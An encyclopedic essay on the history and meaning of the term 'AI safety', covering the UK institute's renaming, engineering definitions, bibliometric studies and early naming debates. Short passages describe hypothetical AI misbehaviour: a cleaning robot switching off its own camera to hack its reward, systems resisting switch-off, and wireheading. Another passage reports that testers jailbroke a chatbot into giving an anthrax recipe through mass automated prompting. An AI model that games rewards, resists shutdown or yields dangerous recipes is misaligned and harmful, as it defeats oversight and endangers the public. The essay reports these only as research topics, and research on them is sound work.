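# The word "safety" in AI: its history, its critics, and its relation to risk, security, trust and transparency

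## What "AI safety" names and how a word can be studied

"AI safety" is a name for efforts to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It has been the name of a research field since about 2015, and since 2023 it has also appeared in the names of international summits, state institutes and company departments. People disagree about which harms it covers. Some use it for nearly any damage an AI system might do, including discrimination and loss of privacy, while others use it mainly for the danger that very capable future systems could escape human control. Historians, philosophers, sociologists and linguists have begun to study where the term came from, who gets to define it, and what changes when a related word such as "risk", "security" or "trust" replaces it.

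A British case shows why the choice of word can matter. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

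These statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much about bias. In that case the old name implied a wider range of work than the institute did, and the new name corrected this. If the institute had done such work, the new name marked a cut. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, so the government kept the subject but handled it outside the institute. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) pointed to a partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory.

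### Four uses of the term

The institute's old name drew on a term that researchers already used for their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a field that takes in technical work on making models withstand attack, on understanding their inner workings and on testing them for dangerous capabilities, along with theory about aligning advanced systems with human interests and, increasingly, proposals for governance. They find no consensus on what makes a topic belong to it. They also give a practical reason to care: the borders of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians listen to. A well-known example of research under this name is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects that a system's designers did not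 intend. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined the shorthand "AI Safety" in 2010, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016).)

"Safety" can also mean a property of a system. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) describes four experts at the institute who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, but after they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Anyone who calls that chatbot unsafe is attributing a property to it, as they would in calling a car with bad brakes unsafe. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that safety belongs to the whole system, including the software around the model, the people who operate and use it, and the organisations behind them, rather than to the model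 alone. On that view, the anthrax test examined only one component, and the danger also depends on who can access the model, what they can buy and who is monitoring them.

A third use of "AI safety" is to name a government remit, such as that of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, The Indian Express reports, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. The British institute's current mission statement, to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, uses neither "safety" nor "security". Journalists still use "safety", as in The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, from October 2026.

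Companies use the term for a department or function. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams that work on safety controls. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and, as usual, shared the result with the company, whose staff try to fix such faults.

In practice the four uses overlap, so what counts as "safety" varies. Deliberate misuse is the clearest example. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), Amodei and colleagues treated protection against malicious people as part of security, a separate but closely related field. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which 96 experts wrote, includes misuse in safety. Kyle's letter instead puts both malicious users and risks that come "from the models themselves" under "security". The second category is close to what Amodei and colleagues had meant by safety. People also dispute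 whether work on bias and privacy belongs to AI safety or to a separate field of AI ethics.

### Safety in engineering, and existential risk

Engineers had a definition of safety well before any of these disputes. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) publish a guide for people who write technical standards. Its first edition, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The guide holds that there can be no absolute safety, and it separates evaluating a risk from judging safety. Evaluating a risk is the scientific task of working out how probable and how severe a harm would be. Judging safety means deciding whether people should accept that risk, which depends on the society doing the judging. A laboratory can estimate how often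 people will fall from a ladder of a certain design and how badly they will be hurt, but it cannot determine by measurement how many such falls are acceptable.

The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), keeps the same idea in slightly different words. Safety is freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", risk is a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the tolerable level depends on "the current values of society". *Safety aspects* also advises writers to name the objective wherever possible, and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from every hazard. An "AI safety team" that followed this advice would name itself after the particular harm it works on. A note to the *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, adds that the meaning can change slightly or completely depending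 on the word beside it, as in "product safety" and "workers safety".

System safety, an engineering discipline older than AI safety, keeps the risk from aircraft, industrial plants and other complex systems at an accepted level. In a passage that Dobbe quotes, Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines it as managing hazards by finding and evaluating them, then eliminating or controlling them through analysis, design and management procedures.

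The engineering definition does not transfer easily to AI. The 2014 guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hiring program that turns away qualified women would be unsafe in that sense only if "harm" were stretched to include unfair treatment. And if the tolerable level of risk depends on a society's values, it is hard to say which society should set it for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries.

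The gravest harms that AI safety researchers discuss raise another difficulty. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that describes the AI safety problem as the possibility that sufficiently advanced systems threaten the survival of the species or leave it permanently disempowered. The second possibility is easy to overlook. People could live on, perhaps in comfort, and the outcome would still count as existential because they could never regain control. "Catastrophic risk" is a wider term that also covers very large harms from which humanity might recover, such as terrorism with biological weapons.

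The standards-writers' 2014 guide could be used to argue for or against treating an AI takeover as a safety problem. In the guide, being safe means being protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and an AI takeover has no accident record and many researchers think it unlikely. But the guide's definition of risk includes severity, and a small chance of losing everything might well be intolerable.

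### Ways of studying a word

Because so much depends on what people mean by "AI safety", researchers now study the term itself. Their methods differ in what they can establish, and it is easy to draw conclusions from one that it can't support.

A discourse is a patterned way of speaking and writing about a subject that affects which claims seem sensible and who may make them. Discourse analysts collect texts, look at which words appear together and which speakers carry authority, and ask what the pattern makes easy or hard to say. For example, the press release about the British institute lists chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse images together as security risks, but puts bias beside freedom of speech among the subjects the institute will not address. This grouping makes bias look more like a dispute over opinions than something that injures people. Discourse analysis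 can establish that such a pattern exists and, with a large sample and careful coding, how common it is. Researchers would need interviews and experiments to learn what the writers intended or whether the text made any reader care less about bias.

A genealogy, in the French philosopher Michel Foucault's sense, is a history that shows how something people take for granted came out of particular struggles and accidents. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault asked how prison became the obvious way to punish people, and he found much of the answer in techniques of drill and surveillance that armies, schools and workshops had also developed. *Histories of artificial intelligence*, the introduction to an issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, attempts something similar for AI. It traces several lines of descent within longer histories of technology and power, rather than repeating the usual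 origin stories (Alan Turing in 1950, a summer at Dartmouth in 1956).

A good genealogy shows that a concept could have developed differently, not that the concept is a bad one. Even if a historian proved that worry about AI catastrophe spread mainly because a few rich donors took it up, the worry could still be correct. Finding out would require studying the AI systems.

Conceptual historians trace a word through its dated uses to learn what each group of speakers meant by it and what they contrasted it with. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck did most to develop this method, and "revolution" is one of his examples. The word once suggested a return to the starting point, like a planet's orbit, but by the early nineteenth century it meant a break into an unknown future. A conceptual historian of AI safety would ask whether "Safe AI", a phrase from the title of a 1995 article in an engineering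 journal, meant anything like what Yampolskiy meant fifteen years later. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the habit of defining AI safety by catastrophic risks is as old as the phrase itself. Old documents could refute that claim about dates, but they could not establish which meaning is right, since an early meaning has no more authority than a late one.

Philosophers who analyse a concept look for the conditions that determine whether something falls under it, and they test their proposals on cases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are applying from the one that guides how they actually classify things. A researcher may define AI safety as preventing harm from AI, yet never think of a paper on privacy as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have, a method called conceptual engineering. They judge candidates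 by whether they explain what typical AI safety projects have in common and whether they help to reduce harm. The result is a recommendation, which only readers who share those purposes have reason to accept. Evidence about usage cannot refute it outright, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a definition too far from ordinary use would change the subject.

### Who does this work

Some of this research belongs to critical AI studies, a loose field in which scholars of media, history, philosophy, literature and politics study AI as an idea and an institution as well as a technology. Leonard (2024), in *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, follows a definition by Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee and leaves out research that asks how AI can serve society without asking whether it can. His list of American centres includes AI Now and five university centres that shared $2.72 million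 in 2024 from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funding agency. He advises scholars to write "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is", because he expects the broader term to wear out.

*The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (Offert and Dhaliwal, 2024) also criticises its own field for having no shared method and relying on single examples. A critic types a prompt, gets a foolish answer and judges the whole system by it, although the same prompt might produce a different answer a minute later. Several critiques made much of the extra fingers that image generators used to draw on hands, and they lost most of their force when developers fixed the fault. Offert and Dhaliwal want deeper criticism, and they think critiques of a probabilistic system should also be probabilistic. The problem with single examples applies to studies of words too, so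 someone who quotes a striking sentence from a company's safety policy has to check whether it is typical of how people there talk.

Critical work on AI safety in particular is more recent. The first Workshop on Critical AI Safety took place at the University of Copenhagen on 1 and 2 October 2026. The Carlsberg Foundation supported it with a grant of 66,000 Danish kroner (*Critical AI Safety Workshop*, 2026). The organisers wrote in their call for papers, the Center for Philosophy of AI's *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026), that critiques of the field were scattered across many disciplines, from anthropology to theology, and that the workshop was among the first events to bring them together. They asked for papers on where the field's money comes from, what policies its members lobby for and whether the field can be described as an ideology.

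They already had some answers. They charged that definitions of human-level AI vary widely, that publishing without peer review is normal, that the culture around the field is privileged, white, male and Western, and that expert estimates of an existential catastrophe differ so much that they are meaningless. Other researchers can check the claim about peer review, but the claim that the estimates are meaningless goes too far. Wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single number, but it does not make the danger small, and neither does the social background of the people who warn of it.

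The Center for Philosophy of AI's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) lists keynotes by the journalist Adam Becker, Mollie Gleiberman, and Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles. The talks range from the role of philosophy in critical AI safety to a mixed-methods study of how people write about AI on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. One talk was titled "AI Safety as an Instrument of AI Hegemony". That title is a conclusion without evidence, and the programme shows only that people are now doing this research.

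## Counting the word in news and research papers

Some claims about AI safety are about quantity, such as the claim that worry about extinction dominates the field, or that safety researchers rarely work with people in AI ethics. Researchers have tested several of these claims by counting conference papers, links between co-authors and phrases in news databases. Each result depends on what they chose to count, and some of the best-known numbers change a good deal when that choice changes.

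### Three phrases in the news

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, has traced three phrases through Nexis, a database of news articles. The first is "AI safety". Her blog post *AI safety* (Making Science Public, 2024) reports that English-language coverage rose sharply shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. She dates the start of the wave to 2015, based on events rather than article counts. That year the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, published an open letter calling for safety research, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI.

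The phrase "existential risk" began to spread earlier. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched on 8 June 2023 for articles containing the phrase and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 English-language articles published since 2005, about 200 of them in UK newspapers. The first British one was a Daily Telegraph piece from October 2007 about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku. The number of articles rose from around 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and surged in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning about AI and hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

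The third phrase, "frontier AI", came under criticism shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the government had let industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich checked where the term came from and reports in *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023) that it first appeared in Nexis around 2018, quite often in Chinese news sources. China Daily described a minister's plan to train people for "frontier AI-related science issues". Scopus, an index of academic papers, had only nine articles with the phrase, the earliest a 2019 paper by Chinese authors on medicine. These early uses were neutral or hopeful. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten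 public safety, and by September the British government was using nearly the same definition.

So Stilgoe was wrong about the words but may have been close to right about the meaning. In the Chinese examples "frontier" just means advanced, whereas the 2023 definition picks out a class of dangerous models. A database search can't tell the two apart. (Nerlich also had to wade through hundreds of articles in which AI was merely the "next" or "final" frontier.)

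Names of institutions cause a similar problem. The University of Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012, so an article that quoted one of its staff about AI could match Nerlich's search without mentioning extinction. A story about the budget of Britain's AI Safety Institute would have added one to the count for "AI safety" in 2024, but the same story a year later, after the institute changed its name, might have added nothing.

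The more serious weakness is that Nerlich counted the articles that used each phrase, not their share of all articles about AI. Newspapers published far more about AI after ChatGPT, so the count for "AI safety" would have risen even if its share had stayed the same. Dividing her counts by the total number of articles about AI would show whether the share changed. Her searches are still good evidence of when each phrase became common, and this weakness doesn't affect the evidence of early Chinese uses of "frontier AI". But her counts can't show that safety pushed other subjects, such as bias or jobs, out of the news.

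### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether published safety research is mainly about existential risk, as public debate often suggests. They searched two indexes of academic literature, Web of Science and Scopus, ending the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following references from 11 influential works.

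They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear interest in making AI safe, or applied only to one narrow domain. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as how to keep an image classifier accurate when some of its training images are mislabeled. The next largest groups cover lack of monitoring (which includes the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a given output), badly specified systems, and weak control over what a system pursues. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with theoretical work on machines that tamper with their own rewards. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a summary for policymakers, reports that only a very small fraction of the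 papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. They compare training software agents in simulated environments before release to airlines' use of flight simulators, and protecting classifiers from manipulated inputs to cybersecurity. They hope this view will draw in engineers who care about safe systems but don't accept the predictions about extinction.

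The search terms partly explain this result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for any method that tolerates bad data, whether or not anyone's safety depends on it, so a search for "robust" was likely to turn up many papers on noise and outliers. The search did not include "existential" or "catastrophic". The rule against narrow applications had the opposite effect, because it removed work very close to ordinary engineering, such as safe AI for electrical grids. A resemblance between topics also does not show that one field grew out of the other. Counting how often these papers cite aviation or nuclear safety research would be a better test of that.

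In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro drew the boundary almost the other way. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, drawn from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. "Safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. General robustness was a separate class, so much of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group would not have counted as safety.

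On this definition, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so safety's share of all papers grew about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Safety research therefore grew much faster than AI research in general. The news counts are not corrected for total volume in this way. Safety's share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, and in 2025 it overtook the share for ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

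The definition of safety was built around catastrophe, but it brought in few papers about catastrophe. Almost three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or ways to control a model that may be working against its operators.

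The 1.3% is a minimum, because the model gave each paper only one main topic. A paper on catching deception by examining an AI system's internal workings may well count as interpretability instead. Another 113 papers deal with scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check. Many researchers study that problem because they fear losing control of such systems.

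Still, two studies with nearly opposite definitions both found that peer-reviewed papers mainly about catastrophe are rare. But a great deal of thinking about existential risk appears outside peer-reviewed papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that they left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, and that a complete study would have to include them. Their review is good evidence against the idea that everyone who publishes on AI safety is preoccupied with extinction, but we can learn little from it about what worries the field's founders or the people who run its main organisations.

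*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, compared safety and reliability research at five AI companies and six American universities. It used 1,178 papers on the subject, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The paper counts bias as part of safety and reliability, whereas Silva and Oduro's rules would usually classify it as ethics.

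The results depend heavily on the choice of sources. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) added 1,397 papers to the 383 in the same pair's 2025 review, mainly from the websites of research organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. It used the same broad types of risk, but the most common subject changed from noise and outliers to badly specified systems, which includes poor modelling choices and faulty benchmarks. The finding that few papers are about extinction is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the other subjects, and "mostly ordinary engineering" fairly describes only a collection that includes general robustness.

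Silva and Oduro's own subject was racism, where their method risked circular reasoning. They instructed the model to put social bias in language models under ethics in most cases, then found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities. They admit that this result follows partly from their instructions, so they also checked the wording of the abstracts of all 254 papers that focus on race, whichever class the paper was in. Only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others were about safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English, but still described the damage as bias. That result doesn't depend on the class labels, and it is the strongest evidence in the study that researchers treat racial harm as another field's responsibility.

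### Who writes with whom

AI safety and AI ethics may have different researchers as well as different vocabularies. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure this from co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". In a trial on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand, the keywords alone had a false-positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

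Roytburg and Miller then used the keywords to classify each paper. Papers that matched only safety terms were "pure" safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics terms were "pure" ethics (2,959), and those that matched both were mixed (609). They scored each author in the same way, across all of that author's papers. Some of the keywords are odd. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a fairness researcher who mentions validating a metric gains a point for safety.

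Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stayed within one group. Of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, and 88.1% ran through the top 5%. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the groups fragile and describe a structural schism.

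The 83.1% is less impressive than it looks, because co-authors' labels depend partly on the papers they wrote together. If two people write a paper about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, the paper's keywords push both of their scores towards safety. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written one of the 6,442 papers together, since its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. The collaborations between the two sides presumably involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to the side they leaned towards.

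Roytburg and Miller checked their result against chance by shuffling the labels at random many times, and the real network was more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the connection between co-authors' labels, so it can't show how much of the division comes from the scoring. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

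The gap looks milder on other measures in the study. More than half of the repeat authors (51%) were mixed. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. If the labels had been shuffled, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would have been connected, so there is some separation. By seven steps, however, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and the average for same-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

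The finding that a few people connect the two groups mostly reflects the structure of the whole network, which is held together by a few people with very many co-authors. With the labels shuffled, 52.9% of the chains still ran through the top 1% of authors, and 86.4% ran through the top 5%. The same people would connect almost any two groups in the network.

I would not conclude from this that the divide is imaginary.

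Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of the safety papers they counted appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. This evidence of a gap between the two fields doesn't rely on co-authorship. But about two-thirds of the ethics papers also appeared at the general conferences, so the two groups often publish at the same places. There still appears to be a gap after these checks, but its size remains uncertain. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Testing that would require fieldwork, because a list of co-authors can't show why two people never worked together.

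### Four ways of handling the divide

In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the tension between the two fields the "responsible AI divide" and distinguish four ways in which people handle it. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other, for instance by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad motives or by dismissing ethics as non-technical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful scholarship, because it exposes hidden assumptions, but that on social media it mostly hardens positions and puts off newcomers. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of getting on with technical work.

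Under compartmentalised coexistence, the two groups attend the same events but sit on separate panels, and one handles fairness while the other handles alignment. This avoids conflict but neglects problems that belong to both. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer, means working together on shared problems while openly stating disagreements. Joint red-teaming is one of their examples.

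These categories come from reflection, not from the count, and nobody has measured how many researchers behave in each way. The count can support the premise of bridging, that the two fields share problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of two ethics conferences since 2018. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They also found that ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in designing it, while safety researchers almost never do.

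The overlap is more believable than the contrasts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected ethics papers by conference and safety papers largely by organisation, so some of the differences may be differences between a conference that welcomes social science and a laboratory that builds models. That way of selecting papers would tend to exaggerate the distance between the fields, and they found common ground anyway. (One of the two did all the coding, from titles and abstracts, so a second reader might draw some of the lines elsewhere.)

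They also used software to measure how similar the abstracts were in meaning, and found that the two fields were growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were moving towards ethics. They caution that researchers now write with the help of chatbots, which may simply be making everyone's prose sound the same.

Safety and ethics researchers both want to explain what AI systems do, but safety researchers mostly want to prevent failures, while ethics researchers want people to be able to hold someone to account after a failure. A tool that helps an engineer inspect a model may be useless to someone denied a loan because of the model's output. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside cases in which the two fields' goals are incompatible, so their map of common problems can't show how much of the divide would remain after people had worked on all of them.

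## Histories of the term and of the idea behind it

Counting papers can show when a phrase became common but not why people chose it. People have worried about machines escaping human control since at least 1960, but for most of that time writers on the subject did not call it safety. Meanwhile, reformers and engineers argued about safety in factories, on railways and in cars, and the word's meaning shifted several times before anyone applied it to AI.

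### Machines with the wrong purpose

In 1960, the journal *Science* published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals). Programs had begun to learn games such as draughts, and Wiener imagined an army using a similar program to plan a war. The program would practise on simulated wars, with rules for what counted as victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, he warned, the program might win by the rules while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. People might also fail to stop it in time, because it would act faster than they could understand what it was doing.

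Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied to Wiener in the same journal that machines have no will and produce only what people have put into them. But this doesn't refute Wiener's argument, because the war machine in his example does exactly what people told it to do.

Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is now famous, but Good was mostly hopeful, and his article opens with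 the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Later researchers made both men forerunners of AI safety by citing them, though neither founded such a field. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cite Good on self-improving systems, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends Good's article as further reading on existential risk. The ideas did pass down to later researchers, but a list of citations makes the history look more continuous than it was.

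Concern about AI safety also has a more ordinary origin. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", a sentence that Russell and colleagues quote. Weld and Etzioni were not writing about superintelligence. One of their examples was a software assistant that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting files its owner can't replace.

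Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001. A friendly AI would have goals so close to human values that it would remain benign however much it improved itself. Roman Yampolskiy, who presented his "AI safety engineering" in 2011, thought it was a mistake to try to build machines that make moral decisions. He wanted instead systems that could prove they were safe even while rewriting themselves. He also wanted boards to review risky research and ways to confine dangerous systems, a precaution that a friendly AI would not need.

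### Why "safety"?

David Scott Krueger, an insider, gives the best-known explanation of how "AI safety" became the prevailing term. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he writes that people adopted it around 2015, in what he sees as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by using a term that also covered less exotic problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example.

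Krueger was a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute. His profile on GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors LessWrong, lists the post among his writings. According to the profile, he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk and now runs Evitable, an organisation that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. He knows the people involved, but documents from the time are a better guide, because he is describing other people's motives about a decade later and qualifies his account with "what I view as".

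The most revealing of them is Luke Muehlhauser's *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”* (2014), a blog post. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, worried that "Friendly AI" sounded whimsical and made people think of C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*. He considered other names for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. "Ethical AGI" sounded too philosophical. "High-assurance AGI" implied more certainty than anyone would believe, and "AGI control" might sound like slavery to people who think machines could have rights. He settled on "AGI safety" as the name he disliked least. People like being safe, he noted, and governments like to say that they are paying for safety.

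A commenter called Toby, who talked to parts of the British government about AGI, said that he could never use "Friendly AI" there without undermining his own points. Muehlhauser worried more that brilliant researchers would hesitate to join a field with a home-made name.

The fiercest objections evidently came from Yudkowsky, since Muehlhauser's reply treats the objector as the person who probably picked the old name. He argued that "safe AI" suggests an ordinary machine with a safety module attached, whereas he thought builders had to get the whole design right from the start. He also thought the word would put off MIRI's supporters, many of whom were technology enthusiasts. They had heard "safety" from opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and to them it meant a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. Muehlhauser answered that nobody takes "computer security"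 to promise perfect security, and that "AGI safety" would be understood the same way.

This discussion partly supports Krueger's account, since it shows people at the centre of the field saying publicly that they wanted a more respectable name. But Muehlhauser was looking for a better name for the same research and did not propose widening its scope. He would use the less specific "AI safety" for audiences who didn't know what AGI was. He also observed that other researchers already used "AI safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" without annoying anyone, so MIRI did not invent the phrase. He came closest to the strategy Krueger describes when he called "AGI safety" a rung on a ladder, from which one could go on to explain the harder problem.

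The agenda by Russell and colleagues, which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, shows this widening. They drafted it with people who had attended a conference that year, and an open letter supporting it collected over 8,000 signatures. The agenda's short-term and long-term parts cover the same four topics: verification, validity, security and control. Under "control", the short-term part includes how a self-driving car should return control to its driver, and the long-term part includes how to stop a very capable system from resisting when people try to switch it off.

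Russell and colleagues included the second kind of problem because, they wrote, the chance of building such systems need not be high to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They also protested that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI", which suggests why a reassuring name was attractive. But they chose the name "robust and beneficial" and used "safety" only in passing.

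The word reached the title a year later, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents. Most of the six worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and the others were at Stanford and Berkeley. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, a negative side effect.
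- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera, which is called reward hacking.
- It can't ask a person about every object it finds, so it needs to work out from limited supervision that a lost phone is not rubbish.
- It should not experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

These problems are harder than they look. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states, but this would give the robot a reason to undo changes that other people made. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor standard when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

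Amodei and colleagues wrote that discussing accidents does not require "extreme scenarios" such as superintelligence, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and vague. Their survey of related work put MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", but acknowledged that people there had already studied some of the same problems. For example, MIRI had studied "wireheading" in advanced AI, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal. Reward hacking is a more general form of this problem. Amodei and colleagues turned such problems into experiments that a machine learning laboratory could run, and they expected the results to help with long-term risks as well.

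"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from June 2016, says that reducing accident risk was "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions". The paper thus treated the phrase as already common and adopted it.

Krueger is therefore right that by 2016 one phrase covered both cleaning robots and, for readers who cared about it, the end of humanity. The wish for respectability is also well documented. It is much less certain that anyone widened the subject in order to include extinction without saying so. Amodei and colleagues may have believed, as they wrote, that practical problems were the most productive place to start. The published texts can't settle the question, though letters from the time or interviews with the six could.

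### The name widens again

Krueger thinks the broad name only partly worked. Yarin Gal, who shared the research director post with him at the British institute, described his own field as AI safety but did not use the narrower label "existential safety" for himself. According to Krueger, people had popularised "existential safety" to stop "AI safety" from being diluted. The title of the 2020 agenda *ARCHES* fits this account, but Krueger wrote the agenda with Andrew Critch, so it is not independent evidence.

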